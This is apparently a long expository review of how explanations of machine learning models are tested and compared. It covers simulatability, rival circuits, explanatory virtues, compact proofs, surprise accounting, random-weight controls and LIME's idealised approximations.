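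Chen and colleagues avoid the most direct leak by asking about different inputs from the one that the model explained, but other leaks can remain. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) examined a method in which a language model plays the observer and predicts how a classifier will label texts, such as short biographies sorted by profession. The method replaces labels such as "surgeon" and "dentist" with "Class_0" and "Class_1" to stop the observer from simply sorting the biographies itself. Poché and colleagues then supplied a deliberately empty explanation that only linked each label to a profession, such as Class_0 to the concept "surgeon". It scored higher than every genuine method they compared it with, although it contained nothing about how the classifier works.

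### Observers who need no explanation

Poché and colleagues found that explanations made little difference when the labels had their real names. On several datasets, an observer that knew only the task and the class names scored above 0.7. The researchers had chosen the test cases so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, so an observer that always gave the correct label would have scored 0.5. Even an observer that matched all of the classifier's correct answers would need to match 40% of its mistakes to reach 0.7. Presumably many of the misclassified texts were ambiguous and misled the observer and the classifier in the same way.

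With so little left to explain, good and bad explanations became hard to tell apart. One method described the concept for dentists with words like "D.D.S." and "teeth", and another with "Scholarship" and "Professor", yet both scored 0.712 on the biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons. The observers were fairly small models that did not reason before answering, so other observers might make better use of the explanations. The differences were clearer on hard tasks, such as telling anger from annoyance. Poché and colleagues recommend using such tasks and including plenty of cases where the target model is wrong.

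Normalising the gain only partly solves this problem. Among Mayne and colleagues' observers, Qwen3-32B improved from 65.0% to 76.9%, an NSG of 34%, while the stronger Gemini 3 Flash improved from 79.4% to 84.2%, an NSG of 23%. The explanations were equally true for both, so NSG depends on the observer as well as the explanation. It is undefined for an observer who is always right without help, because the formula divides zero by zero.

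### Necessary, sufficient or only evidence

Predictive success is not sufficient for explanation, as borrowed explanations, leaked answers and the flagpole's shadow all show.

A description can be an explanation without helping a particular observer predict new cases. Arithmetic explains a calculator's display even to people who could already predict it. Chen and colleagues count a model's weights as perfectly faithful, although the weights don help a human observer. Karvonen and colleagues found that three interpretability tools did not help an observer predict the effects of editing a prompt, but this finding does not make the tools' outputs false.

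Some explanations of single events may predict nothing new. For example, "This response escaped the error by luck" does not help predict the next response. Karvonen and colleagues also excluded from their tests behaviours that shift for no apparent reason, such as a story's heroine changing from Sarah to Anna after a trivial edit. They expect that such shifts may eventually be explainable, but that nobody could predict them from what people can currently state about the model.

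However, an explanation that offers a general reason, as most explanations of models do, has to be right about new cases within its intended range, because it makes a claim about them. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026), which trains models to give predictive explanations, describes a hypothetical model that refuses prompts if and only if they contain the word "bomb". The policy is silly, but an accurate statement of it would show an auditor exactly where the model refuses too much or too little. GPT-5.2's principle of not taking active measures failed as an explanation because it was wrong about the first nearby case, however sincerely or sensibly it was worded.

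A wrong prediction is strong evidence against a general explanation, but a correct one supports it only to the extent that other accounts imply a different result. Few people would expect the names of two parameters to affect a model that had just traced the arithmetic correctly, so the renaming experiment is better evidence than any number of correct predictions that follow from every account.

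## When incompatible explanations pass the same tests

Two explanations can contradict each other and still fit the results of every test run so far. Statisticians call this a problem of identifiability. A quantity is identifiable if the data and the model's assumptions leave only one possible value for it. If all we know about two numbers is that they add up to 10, neither is identifiable, and measuring the sum more precisely won't help. Méloux and colleagues apply the idea to neural networks. An explanation of a network's behaviour is identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed set of standards for validity.

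Many explanations differ without conflicting. "Gemma relies on parameter names" is compatible with a list of the attention heads that carry the names to the answer, because the list describes the same process in more detail. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible only if they explain the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way, but disagree about which algorithm it runs or where in the network the algorithm runs. By this definition, "it runs bubble sort" and "it runs selection sort" are incompatible explanations of one program. Two circuits that can each do a task alone conflict only if someone claims that one of them is the only circuit for the task.

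### A network with 45,000 explanations

Exclusive or (XOR) is a function of two inputs, each 0 or 1, that gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. One recipe for computing it asks whether at least one input is 1 and whether at least one is 0, and gives 1 if both answers are yes. Another recipe asks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and gives 1 if either answer is yes. With 1 for yes and 0 for no:

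| Inputs | Answers in the "at least one" recipe | Answers in the "only" recipe | Output of either recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The two recipes produce identical outputs, but the "at least one" recipe gives the same pair of answers for the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0), while the "only" recipe gives a different pair for each. A network following one recipe would therefore carry different information from a network following the other.

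Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute XOR with two hidden layers of three units each. The network was small enough for them to list every possible circuit, so they deleted units and connections in every combination and ran what was left. Of the resulting circuits, 85 had a circuit error of zero.

They then looked for logic gates that the units in those circuits could be computing. A unit may fit more than one gate. Suppose a unit adds its two inputs, giving an activation of 0, 1 or 2. It computes "at least one input is 1" if we count any activation above 0.5 as a yes, and "both inputs are 1" if we count only those above 1.5. Méloux and colleagues accepted a reading of a whole circuit only if the gates in each layer correctly determined the gates in the next. That left an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

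Working in the other direction, they took two candidate algorithms for XOR and searched the network for units that matched each algorithm's steps. They found 159 alignments with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. By their count, 56 formulas for XOR could fit into a network of this depth, so testing only two probably understates the problem.

The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues repeated the experiment with various logic gates and widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

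By contrast, networks that had to compute several gates at once allowed fewer explanations of each gate, presumably because they had less spare capacity, although the decline levelled off after four gates. It isn't clear which effect is stronger in a language model, which is far larger but also has far more to do.

XOR is also an easy test to pass, since an explanation has to be right about only four combinations of inputs. Méloux and colleagues searched the last few layers of a larger network, which distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 perfect circuits. But the layers they could search had only three units each, so that part of the network was hardly bigger than the XOR network. They accept that the results may differ for large models, but argue that anyone who expects this should show why.

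### Redundant routes

Networks can allow several explanations because they may contain more than one route to the same output, like the spam filter that reacts to either of two cues. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper about false discoveries in the field, gives a small example. A network copies its input, which is 0 or 1, to two units, *A* and *B*, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Three circuits therefore pass the usual test: *A* alone, *B* alone, and the two together. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help choose between *A* and *B*, because they play the same role.

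Switching units on, as Mueller recommends, distinguishes these explanations. If the input is 0 and a researcher sets *A* to 1, the network's output changes to 1. The circuit with only *B* predicts 0, because it contains no *A*. Setting *B* to 1 rules out the circuit with only *A* in the same way, so only the circuit with both units remains. More generally, if at least one explanation answers every question correctly, asking more questions can reduce the number of remaining explanations but never increase it. In a large network, however, researchers don't know beforehand which interventions will distinguish the explanations.

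### Rival circuits in language models

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for rival circuits in GPT-2. Their method learns which of the model's roughly 32,500 connections to keep and penalises any connection that an earlier circuit used. On the sentences about John and Mary, they found one circuit with 1,158 connections and another with 1,289. Both chose the right name every time, but they shared only 96 connections.

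Chen and colleagues argue that the model uses both circuits when it runs normally. Removing either one did reduce the model's accuracy to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing. But the model fails even though removing one circuit leaves most of the other in place. The 96 connections they share may be essential, or each circuit may work only when everything else is switched off. If each works only in isolation, we can learn little about a circuit's role in the whole model from its perfect score.

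In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) found rival explanations within small groups of neurons. One question was who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King* (Scar). Yavuz overwrote 12 chosen neurons with their activations from the simpler question of who the main character is (Simba), which usually made the model prefer Simba. Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12. Among the questions where overwriting all 12 changed the model's preference, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it in 3 of 10 for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B.

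Such rivals were more common when the model had only narrowly preferred the right answer (13 cases out of 15, against 4 out of 13 when it was more confident). Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the data, but the pattern makes sense because a small push in any of many places can change the answer of a model that is already close to changing it. The number of rivals therefore partly reflects how close the model was.

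### Different circuits, same mechanism?

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether different circuits amount to different explanations. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) kept the task fixed and varied the words in the prompt. Each prompt contains five random words, then a sixth, then ten others, then the first five again, and the model has to continue with the sixth. The words came from one of four frequency bands or from a mixture of them. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted three circuits for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, 75 in total.

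The circuits looked different, but the connections found for only one band weren't specialised for it. In the largest model, which has 1.4 billion weights, two circuits for the same band had an average overlap of 38.5% (the connections in both, divided by the connections in either), and two circuits for different bands had an average overlap of 36.6%. When Bayat Makou and colleagues added the connections found for only one band to a core common to all five conditions, accuracy in this model rose by 0.756 on that band and by 0.733 on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the original one. Swapping activations between prompts from different bands also worked as well as swapping them within a band.

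To check that their method could detect real specialisation, they trained small networks to follow one of two rules, either copying from the prompt or answering from a memorised table, depending on a cue. Disabling parts of these networks confirmed that the rules used different components. In these networks, the connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, and circuits for different rules overlapped by 21%, compared with 79% for repeated extractions for the same rule.

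However, the circuits for different bands aren't perfectly interchangeable. In the 1.4-billion-weight model, circuits extracted with less common words were 92.1% accurate on more common ones, but circuits extracted with more common words were only 71.7% accurate on less common ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the circuits for less common words.

Mahale kept the model and task fixed and varied the analysis, using the 15,840 combinations of published settings described earlier. The median pair of the resulting circuits had 4% of their connections in common. On average, two circuits agreed on 60% of examples about which name was right, but some of that agreement is due to chance. If two circuits are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of examples. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

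κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Mahale's circuits had a kappa of 0.015, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. Mahale concludes that the circuits can't all be samples of one mechanism, and offers this as a direct answer to Bayat Makou and colleagues.

The results conflict less than this suggests, because the circuits in the two studies differed greatly in quality. Bayat Makou and colleagues' circuits all kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy, except those in the smallest model. A third of Mahale's circuits had only ten connections, and accuracy ranged from 51% to 95% depending on circuit size. An accuracy of 51% is about what guessing between two names would give. One reason for the low accuracy may be that more than half of the circuits qualified on comprehensiveness, which is high when removing a circuit harms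 the model's performance, even if the circuit can't do the task alone.

Circuits that perform close to chance will make unrelated mistakes. At the size where Mahale's circuits agreed most, they agreed on 92% of examples, within the range of 78% to 93% that Bayat Makou and colleagues report for all but their smallest model. Kappa was still below 0.05, but when circuits are nearly always right, kappa depends on whether they make the same few mistakes. A direct test would check whether the circuits that do the task well under each of Mahale's settings are interchangeable.

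Differences in circuit size don't account for all the disagreement Mahale found. Even between circuits of the same size, the analyses differed 27% of the time about whether the early, middle or late layers mattered most, compared with 38% for random circuits.

### Whether uniqueness matters

People who want to know which algorithm a network runs can't accept two incompatible answers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that they need evidence that singles one out, and the claim that every network has a unique underlying explanation would need the same kind of evidence. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter standards, such as requiring a causal justification for every component an explanation leaves out.

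They also doubt that researchers can always find a unique explanation. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, which describe the world in different terms and make identical predictions. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because no experiment could distinguish those two formulations, whereas researchers can intervene on any part of a network. In the example with *A* and *B*, the question looked impossible to settle until someone tried another intervention.

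Pragmatists reply that an explanation only has to help people predict or control the model. If several do this equally well, we can use whichever is convenient. Wu and colleagues defended their patching method partly on these grounds. But control can depend on whether an explanation has rivals. If an engineer believes that *A* produces the output and disables *A* to stop the behaviour, *B* will still produce the output.

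Joshi and colleagues object more generally that success on a convenient test supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would pass the same test but fail at the real goal. They mention edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone rephrases the question. They don't demand complete uniqueness, though, and suggest that the amount needed depends on the task. Pushing a model towards a concept may require identifying only the right group of dimensions in its activations, while editing a piece of knowledge may require identifying the individual dimensions. This position seems the most sensible, since the choice between explanations matters in practice only if they would lead someone to act differently.

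A more cautious response is to report every explanation that passes the tests, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends, or to assert only what those explanations have in common. The second option works better with claims than with parts. Circuits *A* and *B* share no parts, but it would be wrong to conclude that neither unit matters. The evidence supports the claim that either unit is enough.

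In real models, the parts that all the circuits share may perform the task well or poorly. Chen and colleagues found 20 circuits for the task with John and Mary, with an average of about 930 connections each. Only 11 connections were in all 20, but those 11 alone gave over 90% accuracy. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' largest model, the connections common to all five conditions recovered just 14% of the full circuits' accuracy, while those found in at least three of the five recovered nearly all of it, so keeping only the connections found in all five would have discarded most of what the circuits had in common. Even a connection found in every known circuit may not be essential, because nobody can list every circuit that passes the tests in a language model, and the next one found might lack that connection.

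Sometimes the explanations that pass the tests support a broader description. In the copying task, the common core included most of the attention heads that track the previous word and most of those that find an earlier match and copy what followed it. So "the model looks for the earlier occurrence and copies the next word" still holds, even though the exact connections vary. Mahale's circuits have less in common, since about 48% of the statements derived from them name the early layers and 44% name the late ones.

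## What makes one explanation better than another

When two explanations fit the same results, researchers can look for another test or some other reason to prefer one. They have tried both on small networks that learn to combine permutations. A permutation is a way of rearranging things, and doing one rearrangement after another gives a third. Five objects have 120 permutations, so there are 120 × 120 = 14,400 pairs. The network takes a pair, scores each of the 120 permutations, and should give the highest score to the one that results from combining the pair.

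### Two accounts of the same networks

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed in *A Toy Model of Universality* that these networks multiply matrices. Each permutation can be represented by a matrix, so that multiplying the matrices of two permutations gives the matrix of the combined permutation. On this account, the network converts both inputs into matrices, multiplies them, and gives the highest score to the permutation whose matrix matches the product.

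*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes neurons whose activity depends on which coset, a type of subset, a permutation belongs to. A typical coset contains every permutation that moves object 2 to position 4. A neuron for this coset stays off if the combined permutation is in it. Otherwise the neuron turns on and raises the scores of all the answers outside the coset.

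An idealised network with 25 such neurons, one for each combination of object and position, shows why this would work. The right answer moves each of the five objects to one position, so five neurons stay off and the other 20 turn on and vote for it. A wrong answer moves at least two objects to the wrong positions, so at least two of those 20 neurons don't vote for it, and it gets at most 18 votes.

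In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found gaps in each account. (This is a different Wu from the one who defended activation patching.) The matrix account didn't explain how the neurons multiply when they can only add numbers and replace negative results with zero. The coset account was compatible with many settings of the weights, including some that would give wrong answers because the neurons barely activate when they should.

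Wu and colleagues' account is geometric. For four objects, the matrices rotate and reflect a tetrahedron so that its corners change places, and each neuron's weights encode a pair of corners. Any neuron of this form has both the property that Chughtai and colleagues reported and the one that Stander and colleagues reported. Wu and colleagues also proved that input weights with both properties must have this form. So both earlier groups had described the neurons correctly, but neither had worked out how the neurons combine.

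The new account also explained why networks trained on five objects learn one family of 4-by-4 matrices much more often than another family of the same size. The geometric figure for the first family has at least five corners, and the figure for the second has at least ten. A complete set of neurons needs one for each pair of corners, so the first family needs at least 25 neurons and the second at least 100.

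Wu and colleagues then turned the explanations into programs that calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy for a given network:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network.
2. For each pair of inputs, calculate the margin by which the idealised network prefers the right answer.
3. Calculate the most that the real network's deviations from the ideal could take off that margin.
4. Count the pairs for which some margin must remain.

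If the margin is 10 and the deviations could remove at most 6, the real network must be right. A false explanation can't push the guarantee above the true accuracy, because step 3 uses the real weights. They ran the programs on 100 networks:

| Basis of the guarantee | Mean guaranteed accuracy | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every pair | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Geometric account | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
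| Coset account | 0% | not reported |

The 50.4% is an average of guarantees near 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the rest. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many of those networks lacked the structure that the geometric account describes. The account was therefore right about roughly half of the networks, rather than partly right about each one.

The 0% for cosets is weaker evidence than it looks. Wu and colleagues wrote that program too, and it had to rely on worst-case assumptions about everything the coset account leaves open. They concede that some of these assumptions may have been more pessimistic than necessary. Interventions hadn't settled the dispute either, because the ones Stander and colleagues had run to support their account gave similar results on a network for which the account could not be true. A fuller account that implied both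 sets of observations mostly resolved the dispute.

### Explanatory virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use this case to argue that researchers need general criteria for choosing between valid explanations. They collect criteria from several philosophers and call them virtues, because they think an explanation that has more of them is more likely to be true. Write *E* for an explanation, *x* for the observations it was made to fit, *y* for later observations, and P(*x* | *E*) for the probability that the explanation gives to *x*. Then:

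accuracy = P(*x* | *E*)

precision = the average of log P(*x* | *E*) over the observations to expect if *E* is true

co-explanation = log P(*x* | *E*) − Σ log P(*x*ᵢ | *E*)

unification = the average of co-explanation over the observations to expect if *E* is true

fruitfulness = P(*y* | *E*)

"This coin has two heads" is more precise than "this coin is fair", because it predicts every toss with certainty. It is also riskier, since a single tail reduces its accuracy to zero.

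Co-explanation is the gain from predicting observations together instead of one at a time. Suppose two neurons are active on exactly the same half of the inputs. An account that treats them separately assigns a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to both being active, whereas an account that traces them to a shared cause assigns 0.5. The joint account gains log₂(0.5 / 0.25) = 1 bit.

Conspiracy theories do very well on co-explanation because they connect facts that nobody else thinks are related. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say such theories lack simplicity, and consider three measures of it: the number of entities an explanation mentions, its length in bits, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it.

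Deutsch adds that a good explanation is hard to vary. The Demeter myth about winter is easy to vary, because a different goddess with a different grievance would lead to the same prediction. The tilt of the Earth's axis is hard to vary, because a different tilt would mean different seasons. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation hard to vary if no slightly altered version has a higher value of

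log P(*x* | *E*) − *k*(*E*)

where *k* measures complexity. The myth fails, because cutting out the goddess makes it shorter without making it less accurate. But what remains is "it gets cold once a year", which may be hard to improve by small edits and explains nothing. The formula is useful only alongside the separate requirement that an explanation give causes.

In their view simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary matter most. They also assess four methods by how much attention each pays to the virtues:

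| Method | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering (grouping inputs or activations and describing a typical member) | Testable, and as simple as the user wants | Gives no causes, and is rarely accurate for a complex model |
| Sparse autoencoders | Testable, and use one set of features for many inputs | Easy to vary, since researchers can keep adding features, some with little effect on the output |
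| Circuit analysis | Gives causes and tests them by intervention | Treats each task separately and appeals to no general laws |
| Compact proofs (the method of guaranteed accuracies) | Measure accuracy and simplicity, and generally need causes | Nobody knows how to get useful guarantees for large models |

Compact proofs do best, though Jaburi helped to develop them. The framework also doesn't weight its criteria, so it can't rank two explanations when one is simpler and the other more accurate.

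### Proof length and guaranteed accuracy

The method comes from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). They trained 151 very small transformers, the type of network used for language models, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. These networks attend more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. A program calculates a guarantee about a network's performance. A complete record of that calculation is a proof of the guarantee, so the proof's length can be measured by counting the arithmetic operations.

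| What the proof does | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Tries all 16.8 million sequences | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Checks only sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also uses the fact that attention depends mainly on a number's size | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. It works because Gross and colleagues showed that if a network of this design is right on certain simple sequences, it must also be right on mixtures of them. They also found that, among proofs of the same length, the guarantees tended to be better for networks that fitted the simplified description more closely.

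An explanation is clearly better if it leads to a shorter proof with an equally good guarantee, or to a better guarantee from an equally short proof. If it leads to a better guarantee but a longer proof, whether it is better is a matter of taste.

Small errors with no pattern are the main obstacle to a good guarantee. If 100 unrelated errors are each +1 or −1, their sum will usually be around 10 in size, but a proof has to allow for 100 unless someone can show that the errors partly cancel. Gross and colleagues found that simplifying one of the network's combined matrices did little harm, but simplifying its component matrices separately and assuming their errors combined in the worst way made the guarantee worthless. A poor guarantee can therefore mean either that the explanation is wrong or that nobody can prove the remaining errors are harmless.

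*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) is an attempt to avoid writing each proof by hand. A crosscoder is like a sparse autoencoder, but it reconstructs the activations of many layers from one set of features. The proof bounds the reconstruction error layer by layer:

error at this layer ≤ *K* × (error at the previous layer) + new error

where *K* is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference. If *K* is 2, an error of 0.01 can grow to more than 10 after ten layers, even with no new errors, which helps to explain why the guarantees are still worthless for a whole model. They aren't for certain single layers. Part of the new error arises because several features act on the same neuron at once, and the researchers trained crosscoders to reduce this overlap. In one layer of a small story-writing model, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron then preserved 63% of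 what the full reconstruction achieved, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder.

### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded the work on compact proofs, thinks proof is too strict a standard for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) proposes to assume that there is no structure beyond what someone has pointed out, and to revise the estimate if someone points out more. We expect about a tenth of the digits of π to be 0 on this basis, because we know of no reason for π to favour any digit. The quality of an explanation is then a single number of bits:

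total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The first term counts the things that must be exactly right for the explanation to work, and a lower total is better. The total has the same form as the formula for being hard to vary, except for its sign.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. It looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 2⁸ = 256 combinations of input values.

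| What someone has noticed | Surprise of the explanation | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves of the circuit match in a regular way | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, wherever one half has an AND, the other has an OR | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each TRUE carries one bit of surprise, the same as a coin landing heads. An OR gate gives TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so knowing about the gate reduces the surprise of each TRUE to log₂(1/0.75) = 0.415 bits. The explanation in the last row removes the remaining surprise because it implies that one half of the circuit always computes the opposite of the other, and "A or not A" is always true.

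On this approach, a lookup table is a good enough explanation of a network that has memorised unrelated facts, provided that no other explanation has a lower total. But it seems easy to cheat by restating the fact that needs explaining. For example, "The circuit always outputs TRUE" is very short and leaves no surprise. The approach makes sense only if the explanation has to derive the output from the gates.

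The same problem came up in ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025). The paper judges an explanation by whether it helps an algorithm estimate a network's average output at least as accurately as running the network on random inputs for the same amount of time would. An explanation could meet this standard just by containing the average, so ARC now requires good estimates for randomly chosen versions of the question.

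Knowing the structure can greatly reduce the number of trials needed to estimate a probability. If a disaster requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Seeing it happen would take about 10¹⁸ random trials, but about three million are enough to estimate the probabilities of the three conditions separately.

ARC doesn't expect people to be able to read these explanations, which may be as large as the network. By Wilkenfeld's standard they wouldn't give anyone understanding, though a developer could still use them to find out how often a network will fail. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) reports a method that beats random trials, in some cases with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. The method works only for networks with random weights, which are untrained and so have no learned behavior to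 explain.

### Random networks as controls

Makelov et al. and Sutter et al. repeated their searches on random weights to see whether they would succeed when there was nothing to find. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson et al., 2025) did the same for sparse autoencoders, using Pythia language models and copies with randomised weights. A language model wrote a description of each feature from texts that activated it, then used the description to judge whether the activating words in other texts were marked correctly.

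For the largest model, with 6.9 billion weights, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. The scores fell to about chance only when Heap and colleagues replaced every word of the input with fresh random numbers. Even with random weights, a given word affects the activations in a fairly consistent way, so a feature for that word is easy to find and describe.

The features did differ in a way the scores didn't reflect. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect if they represented more abstract ideas. In the randomised models, most features still responded to only one or a few words.

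Heap and colleagues point out that a random network still performs a simple computation, which the autoencoder may describe faithfully. The description "active on the word 'river'" can be true in both the random and the trained network. The control therefore shows that a high average score is no evidence that the autoencoder has found something the model learned, but it doesn't show that the descriptions are false.

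Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the model. In some versions they fixed the feature directions at random values, or kept them close to those values, and trained the rest. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of editing the model's behaviour, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. They weren't entirely random, because they had still learned when to activate each feature or how to use it. But if a nearly random direction scores as well as a trained one, the score can't be evidence that the model uses the trained direction.

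Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations out of 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of two versions, four types of autoencoder each accounted for about 71% of the variation. But three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mainly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

### Whether simplicity is a guide to truth

How simple an explanation is depends on the language used to state it. In ARC's circuit, noticing the OR gate takes one bit because a gate is assumed to be equally likely to be AND or OR. If there were four equally likely kinds of gate, the last gate and each of the seven matched pairs would take two bits, and the total for the full explanation would rise from 23 to 31. The full explanation would still rank first by a wide margin. But the two middle explanations differ by only 0.08 bits, so a slightly different language could reverse their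 order.

Defining simplicity as the length of the shortest program doesn't remove the problem, because that length depends on the programming language. Changing the language changes the length by at most the length of a translator between the two languages, which matters little for a huge explanation but a great deal for a short one. Program length also counts random detail. A long random string has no short program, even though the only important fact about it is that it's random. ARC is therefore interested in a measure called sophistication, which counts only the part of a description that captures structure.

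The choice of measure has practical effects. Researchers usually judge the simplicity of a sparse autoencoder by how few features are active at once, which rewards splitting a feature into ever narrower ones. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that counting the bits needed to describe the active features avoided this.

Even with an agreed measure of simplicity, the simplest explanation may be false, because training does not always find the simplest solution. The geometric account was equally simple for all 100 permutation networks, but Wu and colleagues found departures from it in all but 55. Some of the exceptions had larger weights and made less confident predictions, perhaps because training had got stuck on a worse solution. Still, the networks more often learned solutions that need fewer neurons, so simplicity was a reasonable guide to what training would usually produce. Identifying the exceptions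 required the calculated guarantees and an examination of the weights.

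## How far an explanation may simplify for its reader

Calculated guarantees and an examination of the weights are of little use to someone whose loan application was just rejected. A complete account of a large model is too long for anyone to read, and one short enough to read omits or distorts something. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of software that identifies fake reviews, describes two ways to fail, which are giving explanations that match the model but that nobody can use, and giving friendly ones that are only weakly connected to what the model did. The dispute is about how much distortion an explanation can contain and still count as an explanation.

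### A loan model and its approximation

LIME, the method that produced some of the highlighted words in the section on faithfulness, is the usual test case. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, describes how it works:

1. Take the input whose output needs explaining, such as a loan application.
2. Make many altered copies, for example with a different salary or debt.
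3. Run the model on each copy.
4. Fit a simple linear equation to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original.

Suppose a lender's model multiplies income, in tens of thousands of pounds, by years in the current job, and approves the loan if the result is at least 7. (A model this simple needs no approximation, but it lets us see what the approximation gets wrong.) An applicant who earns £30,000 and has been in the job for two years scores 3 × 2 = 6, so the model rejects the application. If the altered copies are spread evenly around this application, LIME's equation is

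score ≈ 2 × income + 3 × years − 6

| Application | Model | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| £30,000, 2 years | 6, rejects | 6, rejects |
| £31,000, 2.1 years | 6.51, rejects | 6.5, rejects |
| £60,000, 4 years | 24, approves | 18, approves |
| No income, 5 years | 0, rejects | 9, approves |

The equation is almost exact for similar applications but gives absurd results for someone who has worked unpaid for five years. It also adds the inputs together, whereas the model multiplies them.

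### Rudin's objection

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, would not call this equation an explanation. She argues that an approximation that matched the original model perfectly would make the original unnecessary, so any approximation used to explain a model must be wrong in some cases. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and users who can't tell which cases those are can't trust the approximation or the model.

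The first step assumes that an explanation must reproduce everything the model does, but "It runs bubble sort" can be exactly true without doing so. The second step is also too strong, because anyone who can run the model can check whether the approximation gives the same output on the case at hand. But the two can give the same output for different reasons, and Rudin has a better argument on this point.

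Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Most programs of this kind use age and criminal history but not race. Since both are correlated with race in the data, a rule based on race could match many of the predictions. The explanation "The model predicts that you will be arrested because you are black" would fit those predictions but misdescribe how the program made them. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS's scores and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. She proposes calling such approximations "summaries of predictions" or "trends".

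This example counts most against approximations fitted to existing records. LIME instead fits its approximation to inputs it has altered. If race were an input that the model ignored, changing it alone would leave the score the same, so LIME should give it a weight of about zero.

For high-stakes decisions, Rudin prefers a model that people can read to an approximate explanation of one they can't. A model with three rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, predicted new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. Her advice is good for lenders and courts, whose data come in tables with meaningful columns, but it doesn't help with language models, for which nobody has a readable substitute.

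### Fleisher's defence of idealisation

Scientists often misdescribe things deliberately. Physicists calculate with frictionless planes, and economists with perfectly rational buyers. Philosophers call these distortions idealisations, and most agree that a theory containing them can still provide understanding. Fleisher thinks LIME's equations should be judged the same way. He accepts that they calculate something different from the model and sometimes give different answers, but he denies that they therefore provide little understanding.

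Fleisher's main example is the ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, which relates a gas's pressure, volume, amount and temperature. The law treats the molecules as if they didn't interact, although they do. He identifies three benefits of such a distortion. It makes the theory simple enough to use. It also shows what doesn't matter, since a reader who sees the interactions set to zero can infer that they make little difference to the pressure. Finally, it can isolate one pattern from others that are equally real. For example, to explain why vampire bats share food, biologists model an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Population size and sexual reproduction do affect how bats evolve, but including them would obscure the advantage of returning favours.

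LIME's equations have similar benefits. They are simple, they give no weight to features that make no difference near the case being explained, and they leave out large changes that an applicant is unlikely to make. In one well-known case, LIME showed that a program for distinguishing wolves from huskies was relying on the snow in the background.

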